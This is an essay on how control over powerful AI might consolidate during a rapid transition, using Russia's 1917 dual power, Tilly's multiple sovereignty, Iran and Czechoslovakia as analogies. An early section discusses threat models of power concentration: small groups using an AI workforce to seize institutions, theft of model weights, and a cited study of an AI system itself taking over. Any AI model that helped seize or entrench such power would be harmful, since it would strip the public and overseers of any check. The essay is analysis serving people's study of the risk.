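# How control over powerful AI could consolidate during a rapid transition

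## What is dual power, and why is it compared with the transition to advanced AI?

Dual power is a period in which two bodies in one country each claim to govern and command real obedience. The term comes from Russia in 1917. After the tsar abdicated that March, a Provisional Government of former parliamentarians took over the ministries. Workers and soldiers in the capital had also elected a council of deputies, the Petrograd Soviet, and much of the garrison put the Soviet's orders first. The Bolshevik party overthrew the Provisional Government in November, and by 1921 the Bolsheviks ruled alone.

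Some writers on AI now look to political upheavals of this kind for guidance. Companies, governments and armed forces all have some control over the most capable AI systems. In a rapid transition, AI capabilities and the power they give change faster than laws and institutions can respond. One small group might then remove its rivals, as the Bolsheviks did, or control might stay divided.

### Lenin and Trotsky on two governments in one state

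In *The Dual Power*, Lenin (1917) wrote in the Bolshevik newspaper *Pravda* that a second government, the Soviets, had arisen beside the official one and was growing, though "so far weak and incipient". The Soviets' power came from the direct initiative of ordinary people, backed by armed workers and soldiers, and no statute had created them.

*The Tasks of the Proletariat in Our Revolution*, a draft party platform by Lenin, placed all the organs of state power with the Provisional Government, while the Soviet had the support of the majority and of the armed men. The Soviet's leaders were giving up their advantage by agreeing to support the Provisional Government and limit themselves to supervising it. Lenin therefore advised his party that the government ought to fall but could not fall yet. He rejected "the seizure of power by a minority" and said the Bolsheviks must first win over the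 majority. He insisted that two powers could not exist in one state and that one of them would eventually have to disappear.

Leon Trotsky, who helped direct the Bolshevik seizure of power and later wrote its history in exile, developed a theory of dual power. In *The History of the Russian Revolution*, he argues that it is a product of revolution, never a constitutional arrangement. It arises when hostile classes each rely on their own governmental organisation and the two organisations are incompatible. They rarely hold equal power. Not every conflict between rulers counts as dual power. The Junkers, Prussia's landed nobility, shared the German state with the bourgeoisie and clashed sharply with it, but Trotsky denies that this was dual power because the two had a common social basis and their clashes did not threaten to split the state.

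He holds that true dual power cannot be stable, because society needs a concentration of power and each half-ruling class strives for it. He considers civil war the likely result, but he allows that rivals who fear interference by a third force may tolerate one another for quite a long time before the arrangement breaks down.

This is hard to test as a general law because Trotsky sets no limit to the delay and treats the conflict between the German rivals who did coexist as a different kind. The claim is safer if it covers only rivals who each deny the other's right to govern at all. It also leaves open which side wins. In Germany after the First World War, which Trotsky himself used as a parallel, workers' councils again stood beside a government, but there the Social Democrats prevailed over the councils. Some German and Austrian socialists had wanted to write the councils into the constitution,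 a plan Trotsky mocked as a way of making civil war part of the state.

### Tilly's general version

The American sociologist Charles Tilly kept the idea and loosened it. Tilly's *From Mobilization to Revolution* (1978) drops the requirement that each rival represent a single class, and the requirement that there be only two rivals, since either would exclude most of the standard revolutions, those of France, China and Mexico among them. Tilly calls the broader condition multiple sovereignty. It begins when two or more groups make effective, competing and mutually exclusive claims to a government that a single group used to control, and it ends when one group has sole control again. By definition it has three immediate causes:

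1. Contenders appear who claim exclusive control of the government.
2. A significant part of the population commits itself to that claim, and acts on the commitment even when the government forbids it.
3. The government's agents cannot or will not suppress the challengers and their followers.

Multiple sovereignty has begun when people who used to obey the government obey another body despite the government's prohibition, by paying it taxes, providing men for its army or feeding its officials. Bandits and separatists defy governments in most countries, and exiled dynasties go on claiming thrones, without producing multiple sovereignty.

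Tilly distinguishes this split, the revolutionary situation, from a revolutionary outcome, in which one set of power holders displaces another. Both are matters of degree. He measures the depth of the split by how hard it would be to end, and wants observers to judge that from what they could know at the time, not from the result. He is much more cautious than Trotsky. In his scheme, a sweeping change of rulers requires a deep split, but a deep split can also end with the old rulers back in place or the territory permanently divided.

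Tilly also quotes Lenin, about a year after the seizure of power, insisting that there was "no middle course" between Soviet government and imperialist reaction. Tilly treats the passage as an example of an exclusive claim, the first of his three causes. It also bears on the prediction of 1917, because a leader who insists that two powers cannot coexist is helping to make coexistence impossible as well as describing it that way.

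### Seizure, consolidation and durable control

A seizure is the act of taking the top position. It may last only days, and observers can usually date it because the ministries, the treasury and the capital's garrison start taking orders from someone new.

Consolidation means removing or subordinating every rival centre of power, meaning any body that can make others comply or can block the new rulers' plans. It usually takes months or years. The evidence for it is the reverse of Tilly's test: nobody else collects taxes or raises troops, and no court, party or army can refuse an order and carry on as before.

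Durable exclusive control is rule by one group that no other body can check or replace, and that survives crises and changes of leader. Observers can't confirm it on the day of victory, only after the group's rule has survived an event such as a famine, a lost war or the death of its founder.

The English civil war, as Trotsky describes it, shows how far apart these stages can be. Parliament defeated and captured the king, and could in principle have ruled alone. But it failed to consolidate power because its own army had become a political rival, with a council of deputies from the soldiers and officers. The army purged Parliament. Its commander, Oliver Cromwell, then suppressed the Levellers, a radical movement in the lower ranks, and ruled as dictator for some years. He came much closer to sole rule than Parliament had, but the monarchy returned in 1660, within two years of his death.

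### The basic terms of AI development

A frontier developer is a company or state project that builds the most capable AI systems of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are examples. Few organisations can build such systems, which Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026) attributes to the enormous fixed investment, energy, data and computing resources needed to train and run them. A 2025 estimate put the cost of training one model, xAI's Grok 4, at $480 million.

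Computing power, or "compute", means the specialised chips that developers use to train and run these systems, plus the data centres and electricity the chips need. Model weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training produces and that determine how a model responds to its input. Weights are stored as a file, so a thief who copies them can use the model without paying to train it, provided he can find enough chips to run it. A data centre is large, fixed and visible, so a government can inspect it, cut off its power or occupy it. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* agrees with Anthropic that democratic governments need a serious strategy for securing both weights and compute.

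AI researchers mostly propose changes to a system or its training, write the code, run experiments and use the results to decide what to try next. AI research would be automated if AI systems could do this work as well as human researchers do. A developer could then run a great many copies at once, and each improved generation would do the research for the next. If the gains compound strongly enough, the result is an intelligence explosion, also called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make very fast progress by improving AI systems. Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has warned that forthcoming models could start this process, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

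Whether the feedback would be that strong is uncertain. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* reports a survey of researchers in which the median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive progress within two years of human-level machine intelligence. The possibility matters politically because a developer that automated research first might pull far ahead of its competitors before they, or any legislature, had responded.

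### Who has made the comparison

In *A regime-change power-vacuum conjecture about group belief* (2025), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen proposes that when a regime falls, the default outcome is a takeover by whichever faction is best prepared to seize power by force. He adds that this faction need not be good, sane or popular. His main case is Iran in 1978–1979, though he admits "I don't know the history". Many groups joined to bring down the Shah, the armed forces defected, and the clergy around Ayatollah Khomeini then shut their left-wing, nationalist and intellectual allies out of power. He lists Russia in 1917, Weimar Germany and the break-up of Yugoslavia only as other possible examples.

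Moreover, he is writing about belief. He argues that language models surprised almost everyone and that no existing theory explained them well, so the view that general intelligence had arrived won because its adherents were best prepared to seize "mindshare". Applying the conjecture to control over AI goes a step further than he does.

The argument would need more work before it could support that conclusion. All his examples are cases in which a faction or a strongman did take over, so they cannot show how often that happens. He leaves out Germany in 1918–1919, where the winning party set up a parliamentary republic. He also needs a way to measure who was "best prepared" that does not depend on who won, or every winner will count as the best prepared.

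Rose Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, addresses control directly and ranks extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems. She argues that a few people with exclusive access to a large AI workforce could seize existing institutions, grow rich enough to bypass them, or impair other people's ability to see what was happening and resist. Her precedents are mostly modern military coups and do not include Russia's dual power. She points out that no institution today makes all the important decisions, so there may be "a long path" from seizing power over one of them to controlling everything. She also thinks power may stay distributed by default, for instance if automated research yields only modest gains or if people who hold power now defend it successfully.

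Other writers have chosen other precedents. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses the Chilean coup of 1973 to illustrate a sudden takeover by an AI system itself, while noting that people carried out the coup. Gautam Mukunda chooses the British East India Company in a Bloomberg column, which the Bulgarian site Investor.bg carried as *AI компаниите се борят за властта на правителствата* ("AI companies are fighting for the power of governments"). The Company minted coins, collected taxes, ran courts and kept an army of about 260,000 men, so by Tilly's test it plainly governed. After the Indian uprising of 1857, the British state nationalised the Company and took its lands and army, an outcome that the Russian precedent would not lead one to expect.

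No frontier developer passes that test today. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* quotes Ian Bremmer, who credits technology companies with "a form of sovereignty" over digital space, but their customers pay them fees and do not defy a government by handing over money it claims as tax. Nor do developers claim exclusive authority. The Strategist's *Pentagon–Anthropic brawl demands rethink of AI industry* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, publicly asked whether elected governments or unelected companies should have more power over advanced AI, and concluded that the two might need closer partnerships. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, by Singh and Reuel, also rejects the view that companies and states are purely adversaries, since each can both add to and erode the other's power.

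Tilly's third cause, a government's inability to suppress a challenger, is the most relevant to advanced AI. In *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, Sharma and Monalisa observe that public authority increasingly operates through systems that private firms build, though they deny that technology companies are replacing the state. A government that relies on such systems might find it hard to act against the firms that build them.

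Tilly finds that outsiders rarely if ever capture part of a government unaided. More often, the existing rulers divide and one faction allies with a rising outside group. A split over AI is therefore unlikely to take the form of a contest between a company and a state. Hadshar's fictional scenario follows Tilly's pattern. The US government places AI development under a council of officials and company executives, and the executives gradually come to dominate it from inside.

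### A forecast or a list of mechanisms

The comparison with 1917 does not by itself support a forecast that control over AI, now shared by several centres of power, will end in sole rule. A forecast based on how such arrangements ended in the past would need a set of cases chosen without regard to their outcomes, and grounds for thinking that whatever decided those cases will decide this one. Lenin and Trotsky supply neither, and Benson-Tilsen offers his version only as a conjecture.

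The comparison needs fewer assumptions if it is used only as a list of mechanisms. A historian identifies what allowed one group to remove the others, such as control of the garrison or rivals' failure to unite, and an analyst then asks whether advanced AI would provide the same advantage or an equivalent one. The LessWrong essay *Precedents for the Unprecedented* uses history this way, broadly cataloguing "recurring failure modes" that bear on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. A catalogue of failures shows that a mechanism can operate but gives little evidence of how often it does. Estimating that also requires collecting cases in which the same mechanism was present and power stayed divided.

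## How did the Bolsheviks turn dual power into sole rule?

When the tsar fell, the Bolsheviks had about 2,000 members in Petrograd, then the Russian capital, and held no government ministries. Four years later, no party, army or elected assembly in Russia could refuse an order from their leaders. They removed their rivals one after another, several of whom had already given away much of their strength.

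Russia's calendar ran thirteen days behind the Western one until February 1918. Historians of 1917 generally use the local dates, which put the start of the revolution against the tsar in February and the Bolshevik takeover in October.

### The government loses its garrison

The ministers of the Provisional Government came from the Duma, a parliament elected in 1912 under rules that kept most Russians from voting. Most were liberals, and the largest liberal party was the Constitutional Democrats, or Kadets. The ministers meant to govern only until the country could elect a Constituent Assembly to design a permanent political system.

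The Petrograd Soviet grew to almost 3,000 deputies within two weeks, most of them soldiers. Two moderate socialist parties led it, and neither wanted it to govern. The Mensheviks, Marxists who had split from Lenin in 1903, believed that a period of middle-class rule had to come before socialism. The Socialist-Revolutionaries (SRs), the main peasant party, thought Russia could not survive the war without its generals and industrialists.

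Between 215,000 and 300,000 soldiers were stationed in and around Petrograd, and the police had disintegrated, so whoever commanded the soldiers controlled the streets. Alexander Rabinowitch's *The Petrograd Garrison and the Bolshevik Seizure of Power* (1972) describes how quickly the Soviet gained their obedience. On 28 February the Soviet invited army units to elect deputies. Its Order No. 1, of 1 March, authorised soldiers to elect a committee in every unit and put all weapons under the committees' control. Soldiers were to obey the Duma's military commission only where its orders did not conflict with the Soviet's. Two days later the Soviet made the government promise not to disarm the regiments that had joined the revolution or move them out of the city, which left the government with the ministries but without the use of the army in its own capital.

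During the April Crisis, soldiers obeyed the Soviet rather than their own commander. Thousands of workers and soldiers marched on 20 and 21 April against the foreign minister, Pavel Milyukov, who wanted to fight on to victory. General Lavr Kornilov, the district commander, ordered the troops back to barracks, but they ignored him and stopped only when the Soviet's Executive Committee told them to.

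Milyukov and the war minister resigned, and in May Menshevik and SR leaders joined the cabinet. The new coalition could not agree on domestic reform and was preparing an offensive, and the public soon blamed the socialist ministers for the government's failings. The Bolsheviks had stayed out of the coalition, so they could attack everyone in it.

### Defeat in July and recovery by September

Bolshevik membership in Petrograd, the capital, doubled from 16,000 in late April to 32,000 at the end of June (Rabinowitch 1976, *Bolsjevikerna kommer till makten*, Swedish edition). The party was weak elsewhere, and at the first national congress of soviets in June it had 105 delegates against 533 Mensheviks and Socialist Revolutionaries. Lenin feared that the provinces and the front would crush a rising in Petrograd, and he spent much of June restraining his followers.

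On 3 July 1917 the First Machine Gun Regiment, which had orders to send men and weapons to the front, started a revolt to make the Soviet take power. Bolsheviks in the regiment helped to organise it, but the party's Central Committee agreed to lead it only late and reluctantly. For a time hardly any troops would defend the Provisional Government. Neutral regiments came to its aid after word spread that loyal units were coming from the front and the authorities released purported evidence that Lenin was a German agent.

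These July Days could have destroyed the Bolsheviks, but Rabinowitch finds that the repression that followed soon slackened. Alexander Kerensky, the lawyer who now became prime minister, approved a plan to remove 100,000 unreliable soldiers from the garrison. Commanders at the front did not want mutinous replacements, so the army moved only some of the men. The authorities banned the party's army newspaper, which was soon circulating under another name. Lenin went into hiding in Finland and many of the party's organisers were jailed, but the government never brought the arrested Bolsheviks to trial.

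The next threat came from the right. On 27 August Kerensky announced that Kornilov, the commander-in-chief, had defied his authority and that troops were on their way to Petrograd by train. Historians still disagree about Kornilov's aims and about how far Kerensky had been involved in planning a military dictatorship. Every group to the left of the Kadets united to stop the troops. Railway workers halted the trains, and delegates from factories and soviets met the soldiers and persuaded them not to advance. According to Rabinowitch (2017), in *Hur bolsjevikerna segrade* ("How the Bolsheviks Won"), the affair ended within days without a shot being fired.

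The Kornilov affair weakened almost everyone except the Bolsheviks. Officers lost what authority they still had. The Kadets, who had refused to back Kerensky, fell under suspicion as Kornilov's accomplices. Soldiers would no longer fight for Kerensky because they knew he had negotiated with Kornilov about restoring the death penalty and curbing their committees. The Mensheviks and SRs quarrelled over whether to keep governing with liberals.

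To defend itself, the government had freed imprisoned Bolsheviks and let their supporters have arms. The party then won majorities in the Petrograd and Moscow soviets, and on 25 September the Petrograd Soviet elected Trotsky its chairman. The Soviet's previous leaders had usually told the garrison to put up with the government, but the new leaders wanted the government gone.

### The October seizure

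In mid-September Lenin wrote from Finland demanding an immediate armed rising. The Central Committee considered burning his letters and took steps to keep people off the streets. On 10 October, with Lenin present, it voted to put an uprising on the agenda, over the objections of Lev Kamenev and Grigory Zinoviev, but did little about it afterwards.

Five days later, representatives of nineteen districts described the mood in the factories and barracks to the party's city committee, and only eight thought people were ready to fight. Another organiser reported in mid-October that workers in his district would come out if the Soviet asked them to, but that few would if the party did. Trotsky and others concluded that they should act through the Soviet, present every step as self-defence, and tie the change of government to the second national congress of soviets, due on 25 October.

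Kerensky gave the Bolsheviks their opportunity on 5 October, when he cited the German threat to Petrograd and ordered the garrison to prepare for transfer to the front. The soldiers took this as another attempt to disarm the revolution. The Menshevik Mark Broido urged them to get ready to go and proposed that the Soviet form a committee to draw up a defence plan they could trust. Under Bolshevik supervision, this committee became the Military Revolutionary Committee. It had about 66 members, including anarchists and Left SRs (the radical wing of the SR party). The Bolsheviks picked a young Left SR as its first chairman so that it would not look like a party body.

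From 20 October the Petrograd Soviet's Military Revolutionary Committee sent its own commissars to replace the government's in the regiments and arms depots. It then got nearly the whole garrison to agree that orders were invalid unless the committee had countersigned them. Trotsky later judged that this had settled three-quarters of the outcome, perhaps nine-tenths.

Kerensky retaliated on 24 October by closing two Bolshevik newspapers. Over the following day the committee's forces occupied the telephone exchange, the state bank and the railway stations, and that night they arrested the ministers in the Winter Palace.

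The congress of soviets was opening as the Bolsheviks took the ministries, and the Mensheviks and SRs walked out in protest. Many delegates had arrived expecting a coalition of all the socialist parties, in which the moderates would probably have had a strong voice. Rabinowitch agrees with an earlier historian, Robert Daniels, that the walkout opened the way to an all-Bolshevik government. The congress approved one, with Lenin at its head. In a single night, the Provisional Government lost the ministries and the moderate socialists gave up their place in the Soviet, which might have checked the new rulers.

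### Was it a conspiracy?

For decades, Soviet historians described the Bolshevik seizure of power as a popular rising led brilliantly by a disciplined party. Many Western historians saw it as a military coup by a small, secretive organisation under Lenin's control, with German money and little public support.

Membership figures are strong evidence that the Bolsheviks were no longer a tiny party by October 1917. Their Petrograd organisation grew sixteenfold in about four months. By one count, membership across Russia rose from about 15,000 in February to 350,000 by the end of October, though such totals are rough.

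The Bolshevik party was not especially disciplined in 1917. It had left, centre and right wings, and local bodies often acted on their own. Rabinowitch thinks several of Lenin's instructions that year would have led to disaster if the party had followed them exactly. He finds it hard to imagine a Bolshevik victory without Lenin, but he credits the party's openness and its contact with workers and soldiers at least as much as its obedience to Lenin.

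In elections held a few weeks after they seized power, the Bolsheviks won about 45% of the vote in the city of Petrograd, nearly half in Moscow, and around two-thirds among soldiers on the Western Front. *Democratic Support for the Bolshevik Revolution*, a statistical study, finds that industrial workers voted Bolshevik and that voters rewarded the party for redistributive policies it had chosen to win over peasants, even though these policies ran against its long-term programme.

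Parts of the older Western account still hold. The Military Revolutionary Committee did hide its purpose, and only a small share of the garrison was politically active. Rabinowitch describes the rest as "more an unstable mob" than a disciplined guard, and says they mainly wanted to stay away from the front. Most soldiers helped the Bolsheviks by refusing to defend Kerensky.

They had not asked for one-party rule either. Rabinowitch notes that nobody had publicly proposed a Bolshevik government before October. The many resolutions sent in after the Kornilov affair called for a government of socialist parties to hold office until the Constituent Assembly met. The seizure of power therefore had broad urban and military support, but that support was for government by the soviets and did not settle who would control them.

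### Newspapers, police and the Constituent Assembly

On 27 October, two days after seizing power, Lenin's new government issued a decree that let it close any newspaper that called for resistance to its authority or spread what it considered slander. The government presented the measure as temporary. It used the decree first against liberal and conservative papers, then against socialist ones. Its opponents still had parties and voters, but could no longer count on reaching the public.

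Some Bolsheviks objected. The railway workers' union had threatened to stop the trains unless the socialist parties formed a joint government, and Kamenev was negotiating for one. The moderate socialists at first insisted on excluding Lenin and Trotsky. Lenin wanted the talks only as cover while his forces fought off Kerensky, who had escaped from the capital and was marching back with a few hundred Cossacks.

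Once that threat had passed, the talks failed. On 4 November the soviets' new Central Executive Committee, which had a Bolshevik majority, upheld the press decree by 34 votes to 24. It also narrowly accepted that the government could legislate without asking it first, so the soviets lost an important power over the cabinet that ruled in their name. Several commissars resigned, warning that a purely Bolshevik government could survive only through political terror.

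In December the Left SRs took several posts in the government, making it look like a coalition. That month the government also set up the Cheka, a political police force led by the Bolshevik Felix Dzerzhinsky. Its first task was to break a strike by civil servants who refused to work for the new ministers. At first it could confiscate property and withdraw ration cards, and no court supervised it. By late February 1918, with the German army advancing, it also had authority to shoot people without trial. The government had already outlawed the Kadets as "enemies of the people" and ordered the arrest of their leaders, which removed the main liberal party before the new parliament met.

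The Provisional Government had postponed the election of a parliament, the Constituent Assembly, until 12 November, but the government fell before then. Lenin let the vote go ahead. Siegelbaum argues in *Constituent Assembly* that this gave the Bolsheviks valuable time, because many of their opponents saw the new government as another temporary arrangement and were willing to wait for the Assembly.

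In a detailed 1950 study of the election, the American historian Oliver Radkey credited the Bolsheviks with about 9.8 million of some 41.7 million votes, or 24%. The SRs had about 15.8 million, or 38%, and parties of the national minorities took many of the rest. These totals are approximate, because accounts of the result conflict and the national summary in *Results of the 1917 Russian Constituent Assembly election* covers only 71 of the 81 electoral districts, but no plausible correction would give the Bolsheviks a majority.

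The Bolsheviks argued that the election result misrepresented the country. The SRs had drawn up most of their lists before the party split, so a peasant who voted SR usually could not choose between the wing that supported the Soviet government and the wing that opposed it. Berg (1950), a reviewer who sided with the Bolsheviks, claimed in *The Constituent Assembly in Russia* that Radkey's findings fully supported their analysis, even though Radkey himself was hostile to them. The point about the lists is fair, but the German revolutionary Rosa Luxemburg, who admired much of what the Bolsheviks had done, gave the obvious reply in 1918 that they should have held a new election.

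The Assembly met on 5 January 1918. That day troops fired on a march in its support and killed some of the demonstrators. Inside, the deputies elected the SR leader Viktor Chernov chairman and refused to endorse a declaration that would have subordinated them to the Soviet government. The Bolsheviks and then the Left SRs walked out. Shortly before five the next morning, the sailor commanding the guard told Chernov to close the session because his men were tired. The deputies returned later that day and found the building locked, and the government dissolved the Assembly.

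This fitted a principle Lenin had set out long before. *Lenin and the Demands of 1917* (Hallward, 2024) shows that he supported even the soviets only so far as they expressed the people's will. In April 1917 he wrote that his party would favour giving them power only when they adopted its policy. For several weeks after the July Days, when the Petrograd Soviet had sided with the moderates, he thought the time for soviet power had passed. By this standard, the Bolsheviks could judge that any elected body had lost its legitimacy.

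The SRs had won the election but had no force to defend the result. Some members proposed bringing out sympathetic regiments with armoured cars, but the party's leaders refused because they feared bloodshed and trusted the Assembly's moral authority. Most SR voters lived in villages far from Petrograd and already had what they most wanted, since a decree of 26 October had endorsed the peasants' seizure of the landlords' estates.

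### The end of the coalition

The Left SRs lasted three months in government. In March 1918 the Bolsheviks signed the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk, which took Russia out of the First World War and gave up territory holding roughly a third of the old empire's population. The Left SRs wanted to fight on and resigned their ministries, but they kept their seats in the soviets and even their positions in the Cheka.

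Food was already short in the cities, and the government began sending armed detachments to take grain from the villages, which set it against the peasants whom the Left SRs represented. It was also losing workers' support. That spring, Mensheviks and SRs won soviet elections in a number of provincial towns, and local Bolsheviks disbanded several of those soviets. In June the Central Executive Committee, the soviets' national body, expelled the Mensheviks and the mainstream SRs, the two parties that had led the soviets a year earlier.

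On 6 July two Left SRs, one of them a Cheka officer, murdered the German ambassador in Moscow, the new capital. Their party hoped to provoke Germany into renewing the war. A Cheka unit under Left SR command detained Dzerzhinsky when he came to arrest the killers. Latvian regiments loyal to the government had put down the revolt by the next day. Historians disagree over whether the Left SRs meant to seize power or only to wreck the peace.

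The Bolsheviks treated it as an attempted coup. They arrested the Left SR delegates, about a third of those present at the congress of soviets then in session, and expelled the party's members from the soviets unless they disowned their leaders. The Bolsheviks now governed alone, with no large organised opposition in the soviets and no partner in the political police.

### The civil war

Fighting began in the south within weeks of the October seizure, and full-scale civil war followed in May 1918. That month the Czechoslovak Legion, a force of former prisoners of war and émigrés travelling home through Siberia, clashed with the Soviet authorities and seized much of the Trans-Siberian Railway. SR deputies from the dissolved Assembly set up a rival government on the Volga under the Legion's protection. For a few months separate governments taxed and conscripted in different regions, so Russia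 had multiple sovereignty in Tilly's full sense.

The democratic socialists lost this war to both the Bolsheviks and the conservatives. The Red Army took back the Volga towns in the autumn. In November, conservative officers in Siberia overthrew a coalition government that included SRs, and installed Admiral Alexander Kolchak as dictator. After that, the war was mainly between the Bolsheviks and the Whites, armies led by former tsarist commanders.

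Trotsky, as war commissar, built the Red Army by conscription. He employed tens of thousands of former imperial officers, placed political commissars beside them and sometimes held the officers' families responsible for their loyalty. By 1920 the army had about five million men on its rolls, although many deserted. The Bolsheviks also had the advantage of holding central Russia, with most of the population, the arms factories and the hub of the railway network. The White armies were scattered around the edges and could not coordinate their attacks. In October 1919 one White army came within about 400 kilometres of Moscow and another reached the outskirts of Petrograd, but the Reds moved troops between fronts and beat both.

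The Whites also drove away possible allies. They would not promise to let peasants keep the land they had seized, and they would not recognise the independence of the Finns, Poles and others who had left the empire. Peasants often rebelled against Bolshevik grain seizures, but many feared the landlords' return more. Britain, France, Japan and the United States sent troops and supplies to the Bolsheviks' enemies, but not enough to decide the war. The last large White army left Crimea by ship in November 1920. By then fighting, famine and disease had killed several million people, and by some estimates up to ten million.

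The civil war changed how the Bolsheviks ruled. On 30 August 1918 a former military cadet killed the head of the Petrograd Cheka, and the same day an attacker shot and wounded Lenin in Moscow. The authorities blamed Fanny Kaplan, an SR, for shooting Lenin. The government responded with the Red Terror, in which the Cheka took hostages and executed thousands of people within a few months. Officials appointed from Moscow took over the work of elected local soviets. The government sometimes let the Mensheviks and SRs operate openly when it needed support against the Whites, then arrested them again.

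### Kronstadt and the ban on factions

After the Whites were defeated, the remaining threats came from people who had once supported the Bolsheviks. Peasants in Tambov province were in open revolt by the winter of 1920–1921, and in February 1921 strikes spread through Petrograd.

At the end of that month sailors at Kronstadt, the island naval base outside the city, demanded new elections to the soviets by secret ballot, freedom of speech for workers, peasants and left-wing parties, and the release of socialist prisoners. These demands were close to what many people thought they were supporting in October 1917. Kronstadt had been among the Bolsheviks' most dependable bases that year. Its soviet had rejected the Provisional Government's authority in May, and the Baltic sailors had fought for the new regime more reliably than the garrison did.

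The government called the Kronstadt revolt a White plot and refused to negotiate. A first attack across the frozen sea failed. Some 300 delegates left the party congress in Moscow to join the second, in which tens of thousands of soldiers took the fortress on 17 and 18 March. Thousands of sailors escaped over the ice to Finland. The Cheka shot many of those who stayed and sent others to camps. The rebels had been the last strong armed force to claim to speak for the soviets against the party.

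That congress, the party's tenth, replaced grain seizures with a tax and let peasants sell what was left, a large concession that greatly weakened the rural revolts. It made no political concessions. On 16 March, while the fortress was still holding out, it banned factions inside the party, meaning groups with their own platform and discipline. A clause kept secret at the time allowed the Central Committee, in a joint session with the party's disciplinary body, to expel even its own members by a two-thirds vote.

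The ban on factions was aimed first at the Workers' Opposition, which wanted the trade unions to run industry. The party now had about 730,000 members, and no group among them could lawfully organise against the leadership. In the same weeks the Red Army overthrew the last Menshevik government, in Georgia.

### Organisation and circumstance

Before October, the Bolsheviks' organisation mattered most in the army. Every large party set up a military branch in 1917, but Rabinowitch finds that only the Bolshevik one was really active in the garrison. It placed cells in battalions and companies and ran a soldiers' newspaper with a circulation of 50,000. All the parties faced the same tired and frightened soldiers, but the Bolsheviks had worked hardest among them and gained their support. Organisation mattered more after October, because the Bolsheviks then controlled the Cheka, the new army and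 food distribution, and could use them against one rival after another.

The world war did much to make power available to the Bolsheviks. It filled the capital with recruits who dreaded the front, and it raised prices so much that by early 1917 Petrograd workers' real wages had fallen to about a third of their pre-war level. The police had gone and officers could not command their troops. Rabinowitch doubts that the Bolsheviks would certainly have won in October if a few well-armed and disciplined units had opposed them. The same party with the same leaders had failed in July, when the government could still find such units.

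The Bolsheviks benefited at nearly every stage from their rivals' decisions, none of which required the Bolsheviks to be unusually well organised. The moderate socialists could have formed a Soviet government in the spring but chose to support the liberals. The Provisional Government delayed the election that might have given it a lawful successor. Kornilov's attempt revived the Bolshevik party, which had been in retreat, and Kerensky's transfer order brought the garrison over to its side. The walkout from the congress removed the delegates best placed to insist on a coalition.

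The dates only partly support the explanation, often given by defenders of the Bolsheviks, that one-party rule was a product of the civil war. The leaders began closing off legal opposition before the main fighting started in May 1918. By then they had issued the press decree, outlawed the Kadets, created the Cheka and dissolved the Assembly, and closing the Assembly gave the SRs a reason to take up arms. They went on restricting opposition after the Whites had lost, when they banned factions. The new government did face armed enemies from its first week, and its fear of them was real. War made the repression far bloodier and much more widespread.

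These years also produced most of the strict discipline for which the party became famous. In October 1917 Kamenev all but revealed the plan to seize power, writing in another group's newspaper, yet within ten days he was chairman of the soviets' Central Executive Committee.

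## How did other contested transitions end?

In Iran and Czechoslovakia, too, one group removed its former partners and ruled alone. In Germany and Portugal, armed radicals competed with a provisional government as they had in Russia, but both countries ended up with elected parliaments.

### Iran, 1979–1983

The Shah left Iran in January 1979 after a year of strikes and mass demonstrations. Ayatollah Khomeini, the cleric who had led the opposition from exile, returned on 1 February and within days appointed Mehdi Bazargan prime minister. Bazargan was a 71-year-old engineer who had campaigned for constitutional government for decades. On 11 February the armed forces declared themselves neutral, and the Shah's last cabinet collapsed.

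Bazargan's ministers ran the civil service but never controlled the country's armed men. In January Khomeini had set up a Revolutionary Council, whose membership stayed secret for about a year. It issued hundreds of rulings and laws, on matters from bank nationalisation to nurses' pay. Neighbourhood committees known as komitehs, many of them based in mosques, had taken weapons from army depots and now policed the streets. Revolutionary courts under clerical judges executed hundreds of people by the autumn, often after very short trials. In May Khomeini, who distrusted the army, ordered the Revolutionary Guards to be formed as a separate force. Bazargan protested repeatedly, and compared his government to a knife handle whose blade was in other hands.

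Iran had two governments, but both owed their authority to Khomeini, so they were not rivals as Russia's were. When the komitehs (revolutionary committees) ignored Prime Minister Bazargan, he could only complain to Khomeini, whom they obeyed.

Khomeini's closest clerical allies, led by Ayatollah Mohammad Beheshti, founded the Islamic Republican Party in February. At the end of March, Iranians voted yes or no in a referendum on an "Islamic Republic" that nobody had yet defined, and officials reported that 98% voted yes. In June the government published a draft constitution with an elected president and no ruling role for the clergy. Khomeini wanted only small changes and was ready to put it to a vote, but Bazargan and others insisted that an elected assembly should debate it first. Clerics and their allies won most of the assembly's 73 seats in August, and they rewrote the draft around Khomeini's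 doctrine that a senior jurist should have final authority over the state. The jurist would command the armed forces and choose the top judges, and a council of guardians could veto laws. Bazargan's side would have lost far less by accepting the June draft.

On 4 November, days after Bazargan had met the American national security adviser, militant students seized the US embassy and took its staff hostage. Khomeini endorsed them. Bazargan resigned, and the Revolutionary Council took over the ministries. Much of the left welcomed his resignation because it considered him too friendly to Washington.

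In January 1980 Abolhassan Banisadr, a lay economist who had been with Khomeini in Paris, won Iran's presidency with about three-quarters of the vote. The Islamic Republican Party won parliament that spring and forced him to accept a prime minister he did not want. When Iraq invaded in September, Banisadr directed the war as acting commander-in-chief and grew close to the officers of the regular army. Meanwhile the Revolutionary Guards expanded from several thousand men to tens of thousands. In June 1981 Khomeini removed Banisadr as commander and parliament declared him unfit for office. The army, busy at the front, did not intervene, and he fled to France.

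By then Banisadr's main ally was the People's Mojahedin, an armed organisation that combined Islam with left-wing politics. It brought huge crowds onto the streets on 20 June, and the Guards fired on them. A week later a bomb killed Beheshti and more than seventy others, and another in August killed the new president and prime minister. The authorities executed thousands of people over the next two years. The Tudeh, Iran's Communist party, had supported Khomeini against Bazargan, Banisadr and the Mojahedin in turn. The Guards arrested its leaders in February 1983, and the government banned the party that May.

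### Czechoslovakia, 1945–1948

In Czechoslovakia, all the legal parties shared one cabinet after the German occupation ended in 1945, so the country did not have dual power in the strict sense. The parties struggled for control of the ministries. The Communists held the interior ministry, and with it the police, from the start.

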